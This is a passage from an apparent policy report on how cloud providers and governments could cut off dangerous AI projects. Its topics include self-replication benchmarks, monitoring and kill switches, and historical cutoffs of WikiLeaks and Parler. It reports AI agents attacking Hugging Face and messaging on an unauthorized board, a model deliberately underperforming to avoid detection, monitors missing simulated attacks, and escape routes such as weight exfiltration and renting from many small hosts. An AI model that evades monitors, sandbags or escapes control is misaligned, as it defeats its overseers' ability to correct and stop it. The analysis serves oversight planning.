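AISI tests these abilities with a benchmark called RepliBench. Its tasks cover getting money and machines, copying weights out of a protected system, and starting a new copy and keeping it running. One task tests whether a model can get past a simple identity check. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that several of these skills were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

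*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) summarizes earlier tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of RepliBench's 20 kinds of task. In another experiment, the open model Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of attempts when researchers gave it direct access to the target machine. With about 32 billion weights, it fits on a single H100, so hardware would hardly limit its spread. But it is much weaker than today's best models, and a program that can copy itself is not necessarily dangerous.

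RepliBench scores each skill separately, and an agent that is good at most of them could still fail at one it needs. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, found only two suitable studies of replication, with opposing results, and rated the evidence "speculative". Their review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what the best models can do now. They add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically, because such a test could itself be unsafe.

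METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined agents in use inside AI companies in February and March 2026, a few months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR concluded that the agents could probably start a small unauthorized operation, but that it would likely fail once people investigated it or tried to shut it down.

### What happened in July 2026

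About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorized, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). On the assumptions in the table, 1,200 agents would need only about 96 H100s. They probably used more, since OpenAI found that the agents most responsible had used an extraordinary amount of reasoning. Even so, an attack on this scale could plausibly run on a cluster that a small company could rent.

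The agents got some of Hugging Face's private data and ran programs on dozens of its servers. OpenAI detected the activity on July 19, eight days after the agents broke into those servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team had noticed unauthorized internet access in late May, but the leaders handling a related security problem in early July didn't know what this access meant.

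Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, counts this as both breaking out of a restricted environment and breaking into someone else's. He considers full escape, in which an AI system establishes itself beyond its developer's reach, still hypothetical. OpenAI could stop these agents by ending the evaluations it was running, but if a model had copied its weights elsewhere, that would have stopped only the copies at OpenAI.

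### The search for an emergency brake

Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark raised the idea of mandatory kill switches in September 2026. A bill already before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Its sponsors also want the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order a shutdown when a company loses control, according to the German broadcaster DW.

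OpenAI has introduced its own faster procedure. When its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company eventually wants the system to shut down serious problems automatically. It calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Thirty minutes is a reasonable limit for an attack that takes days, but a model could copy 1 terabyte in that time over a connection of about 4.4 gigabits a second. Limits on outgoing data therefore have to work automatically.

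Monitoring also misses some misbehavior. Anthropic tested its system on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The system missed 20 of them all ten times and caught only eight all ten times, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The attacks were designed to be difficult, so these results don't show how often the system would miss ordinary misbehavior. But models have also hidden their actions in real use. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes one model that found the answer key to its task and deliberately gave a worse answer, reasoning that a perfect score might expose it.

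A brake inside an AI company can't stop a model that is already running somewhere else. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research center at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that chips could stop working unless they received a signal from the authorities every minute. This could work on the small clusters that a cloud cutoff can't reach. But it wouldn't affect the millions of chips already in use without such a mechanism, and anyone who blocked the signal could shut down hospitals' AI systems along with a dangerous one.

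Colgan and colleagues found that US authorities could not cut a data center's electricity both quickly and legally. In two recent cases, data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. They list a power cut as the last of six steps, after measures such as revoking the agent's passwords, having the developer shut down the model and having the data center's operator close the site. Each step can fail. For example, the developer may be unable to shut down copies that are already running on machines it doesn't control.

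Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, told Hall that cutting off a system at one site was "probably technically trivial", but doing so worldwide was almost impossible. In a separate study of last resorts, Vermeer considered disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. He found the effect highly uncertain, and the damage and risk of nuclear escalation too great for all but the most extreme circumstances. Barnett points out that some data centers are shielded against such a pulse.

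Someone also has to decide to shut the model down in time. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that companies had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained substantial resources before anyone detected it. Vermeer doubted that companies would use a kill switch even if they had one, because shutting down a system interrupts their business and helps their competitors.

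## What happened to customers cut off by cloud providers before

No cloud provider is known to have cut off a frontier lab during a training run, but several have cut off other prominent customers. Four well-documented cases involved WikiLeaks, which published leaked documents; Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump; Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence; and Railway, which hosts other companies' software.

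| | WikiLeaks, 2010 | Parler, 2021 | Unit 8200, 2025 | Railway, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Amazon | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
| Notice | No known notice | About a day | Seven weeks from the press report to the cutoff | None |
| Time offline | Several hours | Five weeks | Unknown | About eight hours |
| Substitute | Hosts in Sweden and France | SkySilk, a small American host | Another provider, reportedly Amazon | None; Google restored the account |
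| Lasting loss | Most of two months' income | Rapid growth and its chief executive | Some of Microsoft's AI and storage services | At least one customer |
| Did it stop the customer's aim? | No | No, but it caused a delay | Apparently not | No |

### WikiLeaks was back within hours

On November 28, 2010, WikiLeaks and five newspapers began publishing American diplomatic cables from a leaked set of about 250,000. Attackers were flooding the WikiLeaks site with traffic, so it moved to Amazon's cloud, which was big enough to withstand them. About two days later, Senator Joe Lieberman called on every company hosting WikiLeaks to stop. Amazon removed the material the same day, according to *A Free Irresponsible Press* (2011), a study by the legal scholar Yochai Benkler. Amazon denied acting under government pressure and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service.

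After Amazon removed WikiLeaks from its servers, the site was down for several hours before it returned to its previous Swedish host, Bahnhof, according to Associated Press' *WikiLeaks website kicked off Amazon's servers* (2010). WikiLeaks also used a French host, OVH, which dropped it a few days later after a French minister objected. It then moved that material to Sweden as well. By December 10, volunteers had set up 1,559 copies of the site, according to IEEE Spectrum's *WikiLeaks Demonstrates Web Resiliency*. PBS pointed out that closing all of them wouldn't have kept the cables secret, because newspapers had their own copies.

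WikiLeaks had much more trouble replacing the companies that handled its donations than replacing Amazon as its web host. PayPal, MasterCard and Visa stopped serving it within a week of Amazon's decision. *WikiLeaks and the PROTECT-IP Act* (Benkler, 2011) reports that it apparently lost 80–90% of its income over the first two months and only gradually found other ways to collect money. Benkler attributes the difference to competition. A website can choose among many hosts in many countries, but two or three companies handled most of the payments WikiLeaks needed.

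### Parler took five weeks

After a mob attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend the site because Parler was failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. Amazon gave notice on a Saturday, and the suspension took effect late on Sunday. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, told users the interruption would be brief because many companies were competing for Parler's business. The Desk (2021) reported that a day later he said on television that every company he asked had refused.

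Parler was also losing the companies that handled its card payments, staff chat, user statistics and press relations, according to Matze (2021), *Declaration of John Matze, Jr. in Support of Parler's Motion*. The company that supported its specialized database gave 30 days' notice. Matze swore that replacing the payment system would take weeks even if someone agreed to provide one. He blamed the losses on Amazon's public accusations and on hacking attacks that had frightened off other hosts. But Parler was suing Amazon at the time, and on television Matze had blamed Apple and Google, which had also acted against Parler's app.

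Parler's lawsuit did not shorten the outage. Parler argued that its contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. In the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), the judge pointed out that the next clause let Amazon suspend or terminate service immediately if Parler was in breach, and Parler hadn't denied that it was. She refused to order Amazon to restore service. By then, Parler had only a bare-bones page that relied on a Russian-owned service, according to Rosenblatt (2021) in *Parler loses early legal battle*.

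The New York Times (2021) reported that many large hosts rejected Parler before SkySilk, a small host near Los Angeles, accepted it, and that users could log in again on February 15. The new site was slow, didn't seem to work on phones and wasn't accepting new users, according to WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host*. User accounts survived, but old posts, images and videos were missing at the relaunch, according to InternetNews.me. Amazon had promised to preserve Parler's data so that Parler could move it, but three days after the cutoff, Matze swore that Parler couldn't access it.

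Parler survived but lost its best chance to grow. Before the cutoff, people were downloading the app about a million times a day, according to Matze, whom the board later fired. Parler had also hoped that Trump would join.

Parler's five weeks offline may have been long enough for Amazon's purposes. Amazon Web Services' *Response to Congress Letter re Parler Suspension* (2021) gives threats of violence around the presidential inauguration as one reason for suspending Parler. The site was offline on inauguration day, January 20, and for almost four weeks afterward. Its users could still have planned violence on other sites, so nobody can say whether the outage prevented any. But even a temporary cutoff might reduce a danger that is greatest on a known date, as people who hold the delay view would expect.

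### Unit 8200 moved its data first

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft announced a review on August 15 and disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services on September 25. According to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), the company never looked at the unit's data. Its investigators searched Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages, and Smith, Microsoft's president, thanked the Guardian for information that the company could not obtain itself.

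By the time Microsoft acted, the recordings were apparently gone. The unit had moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the report, according to Guardian extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. There were up to 8,000 terabytes, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. If the transfer began on August 7, as an Irish civil liberties group alleges, and ended before Microsoft announced its review eight days later, moving all 8,000 terabytes would have required a speed of:

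8,000 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ (8 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 93 gigabits a second

At that speed, the checkpoint of a trillion-weight model would take about 20 minutes to transfer. But the unit may have needed Microsoft's help. The Irish group says Microsoft raised the unit's data transfer limits, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025). Microsoft replied that customers own their data and that this customer chose to transfer it. To stop a customer from moving a dangerous model elsewhere, a provider would have to freeze the data before starting an investigation that the customer could read about in the news.

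Microsoft says the customer now stores the data with another provider. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to use Amazon. Azure's tools for searching and analyzing the recordings were probably harder to replace, and Israel Hayom (2025) expected the move to take time. In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that the restrictions were complicating a US prosecution that relies on six recordings.

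The cutoff was also narrow. Microsoft disabled specific services for one unit and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, according to Smith. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign against Microsoft's work for the Israeli military, complained that most of the contract was still in place, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Israeli surveillance of Palestinians did not depend on Azure alone. In November 2026, the Guardian described how the Israeli military had also used Amazon's face recognition to surveil them, according to Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026).

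### Railway's nine-minute suspension

At 22:20 UTC on May 19, 2026, an automated system at Google mistakenly suspended Railway's account, along with many others, without warning. Google restored access nine minutes later, but Railway's service was down for about eight hours, according to the company's own *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026). Google's system had stopped Railway's machines and cut off its disks and network, and each had to recover separately.

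Railway also ran customers' software on Amazon's cloud and on its own machines. That software kept running, but soon nobody could reach it, because the system that directed incoming traffic was on Google's cloud. An AI lab could have the same problem if it trained at Amazon but kept the software that schedules its work at Google. Renting from several clouds protects a lab only if each part can run without the others. Railway is now spreading its essential systems across all three sets of machines.

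One Railway customer told InfoQ (2026) that it had made an emergency move to Azure because of the outage, so an ordinary business application can move to another cloud in about a day. Railway itself got its account back too quickly to need a new provider, so its case is better evidence of the effects of a brief suspension than of switching clouds. A temporary hold of the kind Heim and colleagues proposed can disrupt a customer's work long after the provider lifts it, although eight hours would hardly matter to a 90-day training run.

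### What made a move faster or slower

All three customers that cloud providers deliberately cut off found new providers. WikiLeaks took hours and Parler took five weeks, while Unit 8200 moved its stored data before the cutoff began.

Having copies elsewhere helped a lot. WikiLeaks could put its files on another server immediately, but Parler could not get at its data. Warning helped too, if the customer used it. Unit 8200 apparently began moving its recordings as soon as the story came out, whereas Parler had been receiving complaints from Amazon since November and still had no host ready in January. (Matze said that Amazon had never suggested the complaints might cost Parler its service.)

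Standard software also makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. Almost any web server can deliver documents, and most large clouds can store recordings, but a customer that relies on one company's AI tools has to rebuild part of its system elsewhere. In late 2020, Amazon tried to sell Parler Amazon's database and other software. Parler (2021) told the court that switching to them would have made it hard to leave Amazon. If Parler had agreed, its outage might have been longer.

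The most important factor was probably whether another provider would accept the customer. Bahnhof had hosted WikiLeaks before and took it back immediately. Parler needed only ordinary servers, which hundreds of companies could have supplied, but it spent weeks looking for one that would. Public pressure on many companies slowed Parler down more than any technical problem that Matze described. The pressure did not stop Parler permanently, because one small host was enough to bring it back online.

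### How far this carries over to AI

None of these customers needed tens of thousands of linked AI chips. A company like SkySilk can host a social network but not a frontier training run, for which there are probably between zero and four alternative hosts. A lab looking for one would be in a similar position to WikiLeaks when it needed a way to collect donations after PayPal, MasterCard and Visa had all refused, which was harder than finding a web server. Benkler's explanation of why WikiLeaks failed to replace the payment companies therefore supports the backstop view for frontier training, provided that the few companies able to host the run all refuse. Even if a lab found a willing host, restarting the run would involve delays that none of these customers faced.

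These cases are much closer to what a small group with a finished model would face. Such a group may need only two rented machines, so if one provider refuses to serve it, it can copy the weights to another, as WikiLeaks did with its files. Published weights are even harder to withdraw because thousands of people may already have them, just as newspapers already had copies of the WikiLeaks cables. An escaped AI agent would have more difficulty running copies of itself than volunteers had copying the WikiLeaks site, because a copy of a website needs only a little space on a cheap server, while each running copy of a large model needs expensive chips.

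Parler's business partners left at the same time as its host, and Parler had no income while it was offline. A lab that rents its computing could also lose customers and investors while looking for new chips, if its provider publicly accused it of building something dangerous. A lab with several suppliers and billions of dollars in cash would survive this better than Parler did, but would also have far larger bills.

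### Cutoffs that left no record

These four customers are a poor sample, since people know about them only because they were famous or complained in public. Amazon Web Services told Congress that in 2020 it acted against prohibited content, or the machines hosting it, on about 75 accounts, not counting cases of spam, malware and phishing. That count doesn't include Parler, which Amazon suspended in 2021. Amazon did not say what happened to the customers who held the 75 accounts.

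Some customers may have given up after a provider cut them off or refused them service. A startup that drops its project after being refused 1,000 chips has no reason to announce it, so the most successful refusals may never become public. Amazon said that most complaints end with the customer removing the material, which means the threat of suspension often works without a cutoff. But a customer that quietly moves to another host the next day leaves no public record either. The missing cases could therefore make cutoffs look either less or more effective than they are.

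Fame also affected what happened to the customers in the table. More than a thousand volunteers with servers came to help WikiLeaks because it was famous, but most of the companies that could have hosted Parler were scared off by its fame. If a provider refused an AI project without telling anyone, supporters would not rush to help the project, but other providers would have no warning when it came to them.

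## Whether providers would refuse, and refuse together

A frontier lab that loses its provider has at most about four other companies to ask, and the cutoff stops the lab only if all of them refuse. Each would have to know that the project was dangerous, be willing to lose the customer's money, and resist taking business that the others had given up.

### What a provider can see

A cloud provider's records of payments, chip-hours and data traffic allow a rough estimate of the size of a training run. A customer that uses 160,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days pays for about 346 million chip-hours:

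346 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 5 × 10^26 operations

That is the size of the Grok 4 run. But the 0.4 is the provider's guess at the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer achieves. If the customer achieved only 11%, as Colossus 1's owner reportedly did, the same bill would cover 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

Providers cannot tell from these records what the model is for or how it behaves. Microsoft, for example, learned from a newspaper what Unit 8200 was storing on its cloud. Providers that also use their customers' models know somewhat more. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all buy Anthropic's models, so their engineers might notice dangerous behavior in a released model, but probably not in one still in training. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these suppliers may "gain insight" into how its business runs and how much compute it needs, as Forlini reported, but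 such knowledge is more useful to a competitor than to a safety investigator. The first warning about a model still in training would more likely come from the lab's staff, or from an evaluator or government with access to the lab.

### Know-your-customer rules

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a detailed version of these rules, modeled on those for banks. The US government would set a threshold in total operations, high enough to exempt most customers, and revise it as training methods improved. Providers would verify the identity of any customer above the threshold, look for signs of fraud and keep records. They would report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government, which could then require them to deny access. The Commerce Department would run the scheme.

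Egan and Heim preferred this to a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers. A government can't take back an exported chip, but a provider can end cloud access at any time and knows how much computing each customer uses. They also wanted providers to check that each customer was a real legal entity, partly so that an AI system couldn't rent machines for itself.

The scheme covers training large models but not running them, so it would miss a small group running a finished model. A developer could also split a training run among several providers, and Egan and Heim thought providers would have to work together to catch this.

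An identity check adds little for a frontier lab. The reports would be more useful, because an office that received them from every provider could add up the pieces of a training run split across them, or notice when a customer refused by one provider went to another. But the reports would mainly describe who was training and on how many chips, so someone would have to supply the evidence of danger separately.

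In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report those training large models, but by June 2026 the US had no such binding rule. The November 2026 export rule gives data center operators a strong reason to find out where a customer is headquartered, but little reason to ask whether the customer's model is dangerous.

### SpaceX and Anthropic

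SpaceX's lease of machines to Anthropic is the best public evidence on whether a provider would give up a big customer. Three months before the deal, Musk called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic". He claimed the right to take the machines back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, but the press release announcing the lease did not mention that right, according to Roytburg.

SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison quotes, gave the terms two weeks later. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either company could leave on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, quotes Musk calling the deal a 180-day lease on May 28. He said he had told Anthropic that SpaceX might need the machines back "if compute gets super tight", which is a much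 more ordinary reason to evict a customer than harm to humanity.

The next day, the US securities regulator asked whether SpaceX had considered filing the contracts publicly. Companies have to file a contract that their business substantially depends on. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX replied that it did not depend on this one, because it could easily find other customers or use the capacity for its own models, and that either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences". SpaceX was arguing to keep the contracts out of its filings, and without them outsiders can't check whether Musk's clause exists.

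The deal then grew. In June, it covered about 325,000 chips, and either company could give notice after three months. By October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, and the earliest date for giving notice had moved to January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other.

If Anthropic's models became dangerous before then, SpaceX could not use the ordinary exit clause and would have to rely on Musk's clause, if there is one, or on some other breach of contract. After that point, SpaceX could give notice without proving anything, but a lab could start and finish a 90-day training run before the notice expired. The exit clause might help a provider that has slowly come to distrust its customer, but it would be almost useless in an emergency.

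### Who has leverage over whom

SpaceX would also lose a lot of money. Anthropic provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*. The share was 19.5% a quarter earlier. SpaceX's AI business made its first profit in the third quarter, according to 杨, in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光*. Once SpaceX delivers all the computing it has agreed to provide, Anthropic will pay about $9.3 billion a quarter. If SpaceX's other revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of about $9.5 billion, Anthropic would provide nearly half of SpaceX's revenue.

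SpaceX said in June that it could easily replace Anthropic, but it was trying to show that it didn't depend on the deal. Anthropic's rent has more than doubled since then, and SpaceX would need about 20 more customers the size of Reflection AI to replace it. If SpaceX took two months to rent out the machines again, it would lose about $6.2 billion while servicing $40 billion of new debt.

Anthropic pays heavily for a lease that is this easy to end. At the June price, each chip cost it about $5.27 an hour, while OpenAI paid very roughly $2 per H100-equivalent per hour for cloud computing in 2025. The real difference is smaller because some of SpaceX's chips are much faster than an H100. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of its spending on compute and infrastructure, and told investors that this "costs significantly more"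 than its multi-year deals. Cape Fear Advisors noticed that SpaceX's largest customer paid almost exactly the same amount that quarter, although neither company connects the two figures in its filing. Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with its own long leases as those sites open.

Each company can therefore threaten to leave, and market conditions determine whose threat is stronger. While chips are scarce, SpaceX can find other tenants more easily than Anthropic can find a data center to replace Colossus, but in a glut SpaceX would be stuck with empty buildings. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google's cloud business, told Roytburg that he expected Anthropic to have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. Anthropic's ability to use several kinds of chip also reduces the damage any single supplier can do.

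### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are tied to Anthropic for longer. According to its amended prospectus, Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver, so a supplier that withdrew its machines would presumably stop being paid. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. An unjustified cutoff might well be such a breach, and Anthropic could then take its future spending elsewhere.

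The suppliers' shares in Anthropic may matter more than the rent. Amazon has $6.2 billion of old loans to Anthropic that it couldn't convert into shares without exceeding its limit of 12% of the company, so its holding must have been close to that limit. Investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion when it joined the stock market in November, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). If Amazon now holds 10%, its stake is worth $200 billion, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost it $20 billion. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average less than $12 billion a year. Amazon would therefore have to expect very serious harm from a model before it publicly accused Anthropic.

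Some investors could withhold money instead of closing an account. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion of further financing and Amazon up to $15 billion, both subject to conditions. The conditions Zinner lists concern revenue and computing capacity, but a future agreement could include one on safety. Holding back $5 billion would be far less drastic than closing an account.

New suppliers may find it easier to back out than existing ones. Of Anthropic's roughly $895 billion in total commitments, about $214 billion is for arrangements that someone can still terminate or that depend on something yet to happen, such as a supplier finding a building or a loan. A neocloud that became worried before delivery might be able to let such a deal lapse. Anthropic also warned investors that if its suppliers lost their financing, computing capacity might arrive late, cost more or never arrive.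 Lenders could therefore stop some of this computing by withdrawing financing, without any provider deciding anything about safety.

But competition pushes providers toward refusing, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all develop AI models. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and that many customers can leave with little or no notice. If Anthropic lost its cloud computing, many of these businesses would move to Google's or OpenAI's models. Google would gain customers, and OpenAI would need more chips, perhaps from the same clouds that had refused Anthropic.

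A provider might refuse a rival too readily. This is also a problem for a safety cutoff, because a warning about an AI company is easy to dismiss when it comes from a competitor. If SpaceX cut off Anthropic, saying it endangered humanity, and then trained Grok on the same chips, Amazon could reasonably doubt the explanation and accept Anthropic as a customer.

The companies' legal duties differ too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, it has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have no such duty. Their directors could still refuse a customer on safety grounds, since American courts rarely overrule business decisions made in good faith. But the directors would have to justify the cost to shareholders.

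A large provider would probably refuse a customer like Anthropic if the danger were obvious and public. A provider with only private doubts and weak evidence seems more likely to ask questions or delay new capacity. Microsoft took seven weeks to act against Unit 8200 after a detailed press report, and even then it kept most of the contract.

### Why one willing host is enough

Suppose a refused developer wants 500,000 chips for 90 days and will pay about $2.2 billion, the rough market price. Most of that is profit for a provider with idle machines. An analyst quoted by Roytburg estimated that SpaceX would earn more than $2.5 billion in cash on $3–4 billion of annual rent from Colossus 1, because it had already built the data center. If 70% of the $2.2 billion is profit, the provider gains about $1.5 billion.

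Now suppose that hosting the project costs the host $0.5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. If the project succeeds anywhere, every provider, including the host, also loses $0.6 billion through stricter laws and damage to its other business. Both amounts are invented. If the project succeeds, the host still gains about $0.4 billion ($1.5 billion − $0.5 billion − $0.6 billion).

When chips are scarce, the provider could rent them to someone else at the market price, so it gains only what the developer pays above that price. If the developer offers 20% more, the provider gains about $0.4 billion in extra revenue, but hosting still leaves it about $0.7 billion worse off overall.

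| The provider's position | Everyone refuses | This provider hosts | Another provider hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has idle chips | 0 | +$0.4 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Its chips are in demand, and the developer offers 20% extra | 0 | −$0.7 billion | −$0.6 billion |

A provider does better by hosting the project if its chips are idle and by refusing if they are in demand, whatever it expects other providers to do. If one provider has idle chips, the project will still go ahead even if all the others keep their promises to refuse.

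A rich enough developer can still tempt a provider by paying above the market price. If the provider believes that everyone else will refuse, the developer has to offer more than 50% above that price to cover the $1.1 billion of costs. If the provider believes that someone else will host the project anyway, it expects to lose $0.6 billion whether or not it refuses, so an offer about 23% above the market price is enough. A rumor that one company is about to accept could therefore make the others cheaper to persuade.

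Fear of the project will lead providers to refuse it only if they trust one another to refuse too. Suppose each expects to lose $5 billion if the project succeeds, and a provider with idle chips could earn $1 billion by hosting it. That provider would refuse if it thought the others would, because hosting would leave it $4 billion worse off. But if it was sure that another company would accept the customer, it would host the project itself and lose $4 billion instead of $5 billion.

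A joint refusal becomes much less likely as the number of possible hosts grows. If each host independently refuses with a probability of 90%, the chance that all refuse is 73% for three hosts and 43% for eight. A small group with a finished model could try perhaps 200 neoclouds. Even if each refused with a probability of 99%, the chance that all 200 would refuse is only 13%. The decisions wouldn't be independent, though, because providers read the same news and sometimes depend on the same large customers. That might make them more likely to all refuse when the evidence is public, but also more likely to all make the same mistake when that evidence is wrong.

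Scarcity is the best reason to expect the few frontier hosts to hold out today, and it may not last.

### Antitrust law

Providers could reassure one another by agreeing to refuse together, though that might be illegal. American law generally lets a company choose its customers, but when competitors agree not to serve someone, courts may treat the agreement as a *group boycott* that violates the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. A lab that won such a case could collect three times its losses, which would be a very large sum for a company that spends almost $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure.

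Good intentions are a weak defense in antitrust cases. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Court rejected the defense that competition itself was unreasonable. An agreement to refuse one dangerous project rests on a narrower claim, and a court might view it more favorably. But courts have been hardest on boycotts by powerful companies that deny a competitor something it needs, and hyperscalers that jointly refused compute to a rival AI lab would closely fit that description.

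Providers can still reach the same decision separately. If a lab or a government published convincing evidence of danger, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each refuse service without talking to one another. PayPal, MasterCard and Visa all dropped WikiLeaks within a week of one another. The law also lets competitors jointly ask the government for a rule or an order.

Private warnings between providers are legally riskier. If Google told Microsoft that a customer was building something dangerous and both refused it the next day, the customer's lawyers could present the conversation as evidence that the companies had agreed to refuse it. Egan and Heim asked the US government to publish guidance on how providers could share information without breaking antitrust law. Their scheme would avoid part of the problem, since providers would report to the Commerce Department, which could then decide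 whom to warn.

Two existing arrangements help companies share warnings, but neither commits anyone to refuse a customer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. Its members at the time included Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Oracle, CoreWeave and Elon Musk's xAI, which own very large clusters, were not members. A 2015 law also gave companies antitrust protection for exchanging information about cyber threats, though Congress wrote it to expire after ten years. A warning that an AI agent was breaking into computers would fit such a law better than a warning that a lab's next model might be dangerous.

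### Nvidia as a gatekeeper

Nvidia could make coordination easier because it sells chips to nearly all the neoclouds. If it supplied only those that rented to approved customers, the neoclouds would not have to agree among themselves. Each would know that it might lose access to the next generation of chips if it accepted a refused project, and that its competitors faced the same risk. In the payoff example, losing $2 billion of future profit would turn the idle-chip host's gain of $0.4 billion into a loss of $1.6 billion.

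According to reports in 2026, Nvidia tried to restrict who could lease its chips to customers it had approved, though Nvidia denied this. The reaction to the November export rule is better evidence that such pressure could work, since sellers of Nvidia chips reportedly refused to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese firms. But those sellers were responding to a government rule and had a simple test to apply. A chip company would find it much harder to judge whether a lab's unreleased model is dangerous, because it knows even less about the lab's work than the cloud provider does.

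American courts usually treat a supplier's conditions on its own customers more leniently than an agreement among competitors. Nvidia would still face some legal risk, because it dominates the market and a court could find that it had organized a boycott on the neoclouds' behalf. It would also have financial reasons to hesitate, because it has guaranteed part of OpenAI's Ohio campus and, like AMD and Broadcom, bought Anthropic shares in the private sale that accompanied the stock market listing.

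Nvidia has the most influence over companies that need its chips and have few alternatives, including most neoclouds. A small group or an escaped agent might try to rent from many of these neoclouds, but Nvidia would rarely hear about a customer renting two machines. Nvidia has less influence over Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips and are among the few companies that could host a frontier run.

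## Government orders to every domestic provider

A voluntary refusal fails if one provider is willing to host the project, but a government order could prevent any domestic provider from doing so. In the earlier payoff example, a provider with idle chips gained about $0.4 billion by hosting a project that everyone else had refused. If the government fined any host $5 billion, that provider would lose $4.6 billion. Providers would no longer have to trust one another to refuse, because no domestic competitor could legally take the customer. They would also run little antitrust risk, since each would be following a government order rather than an agreement with its competitors.

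An order can also stop a developer that owns its data centers if the order covers everyone who runs large clusters, not just companies that sell cloud services. For example, a government could threaten to penalize Google if it kept training.

Orders work less well against the other kinds of actor. A state that backs a project won't order its own cloud providers to stop it. If a small group rents two machines, the provider will rarely know that the order applies to that group. A fine wouldn't deter an escaped AI agent, although an order could make every American provider search for copies of the same model simultaneously.

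### What American law allows

The US government came closest to such an order in June 2026, when it used export law to make Anthropic withdraw its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That order did not cover cloud providers, and no existing American law clearly allows the government to order them to stop serving a domestic project.

Export controls are the fastest tool. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a license for particular exports. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation a new rule would need, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Commerce has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

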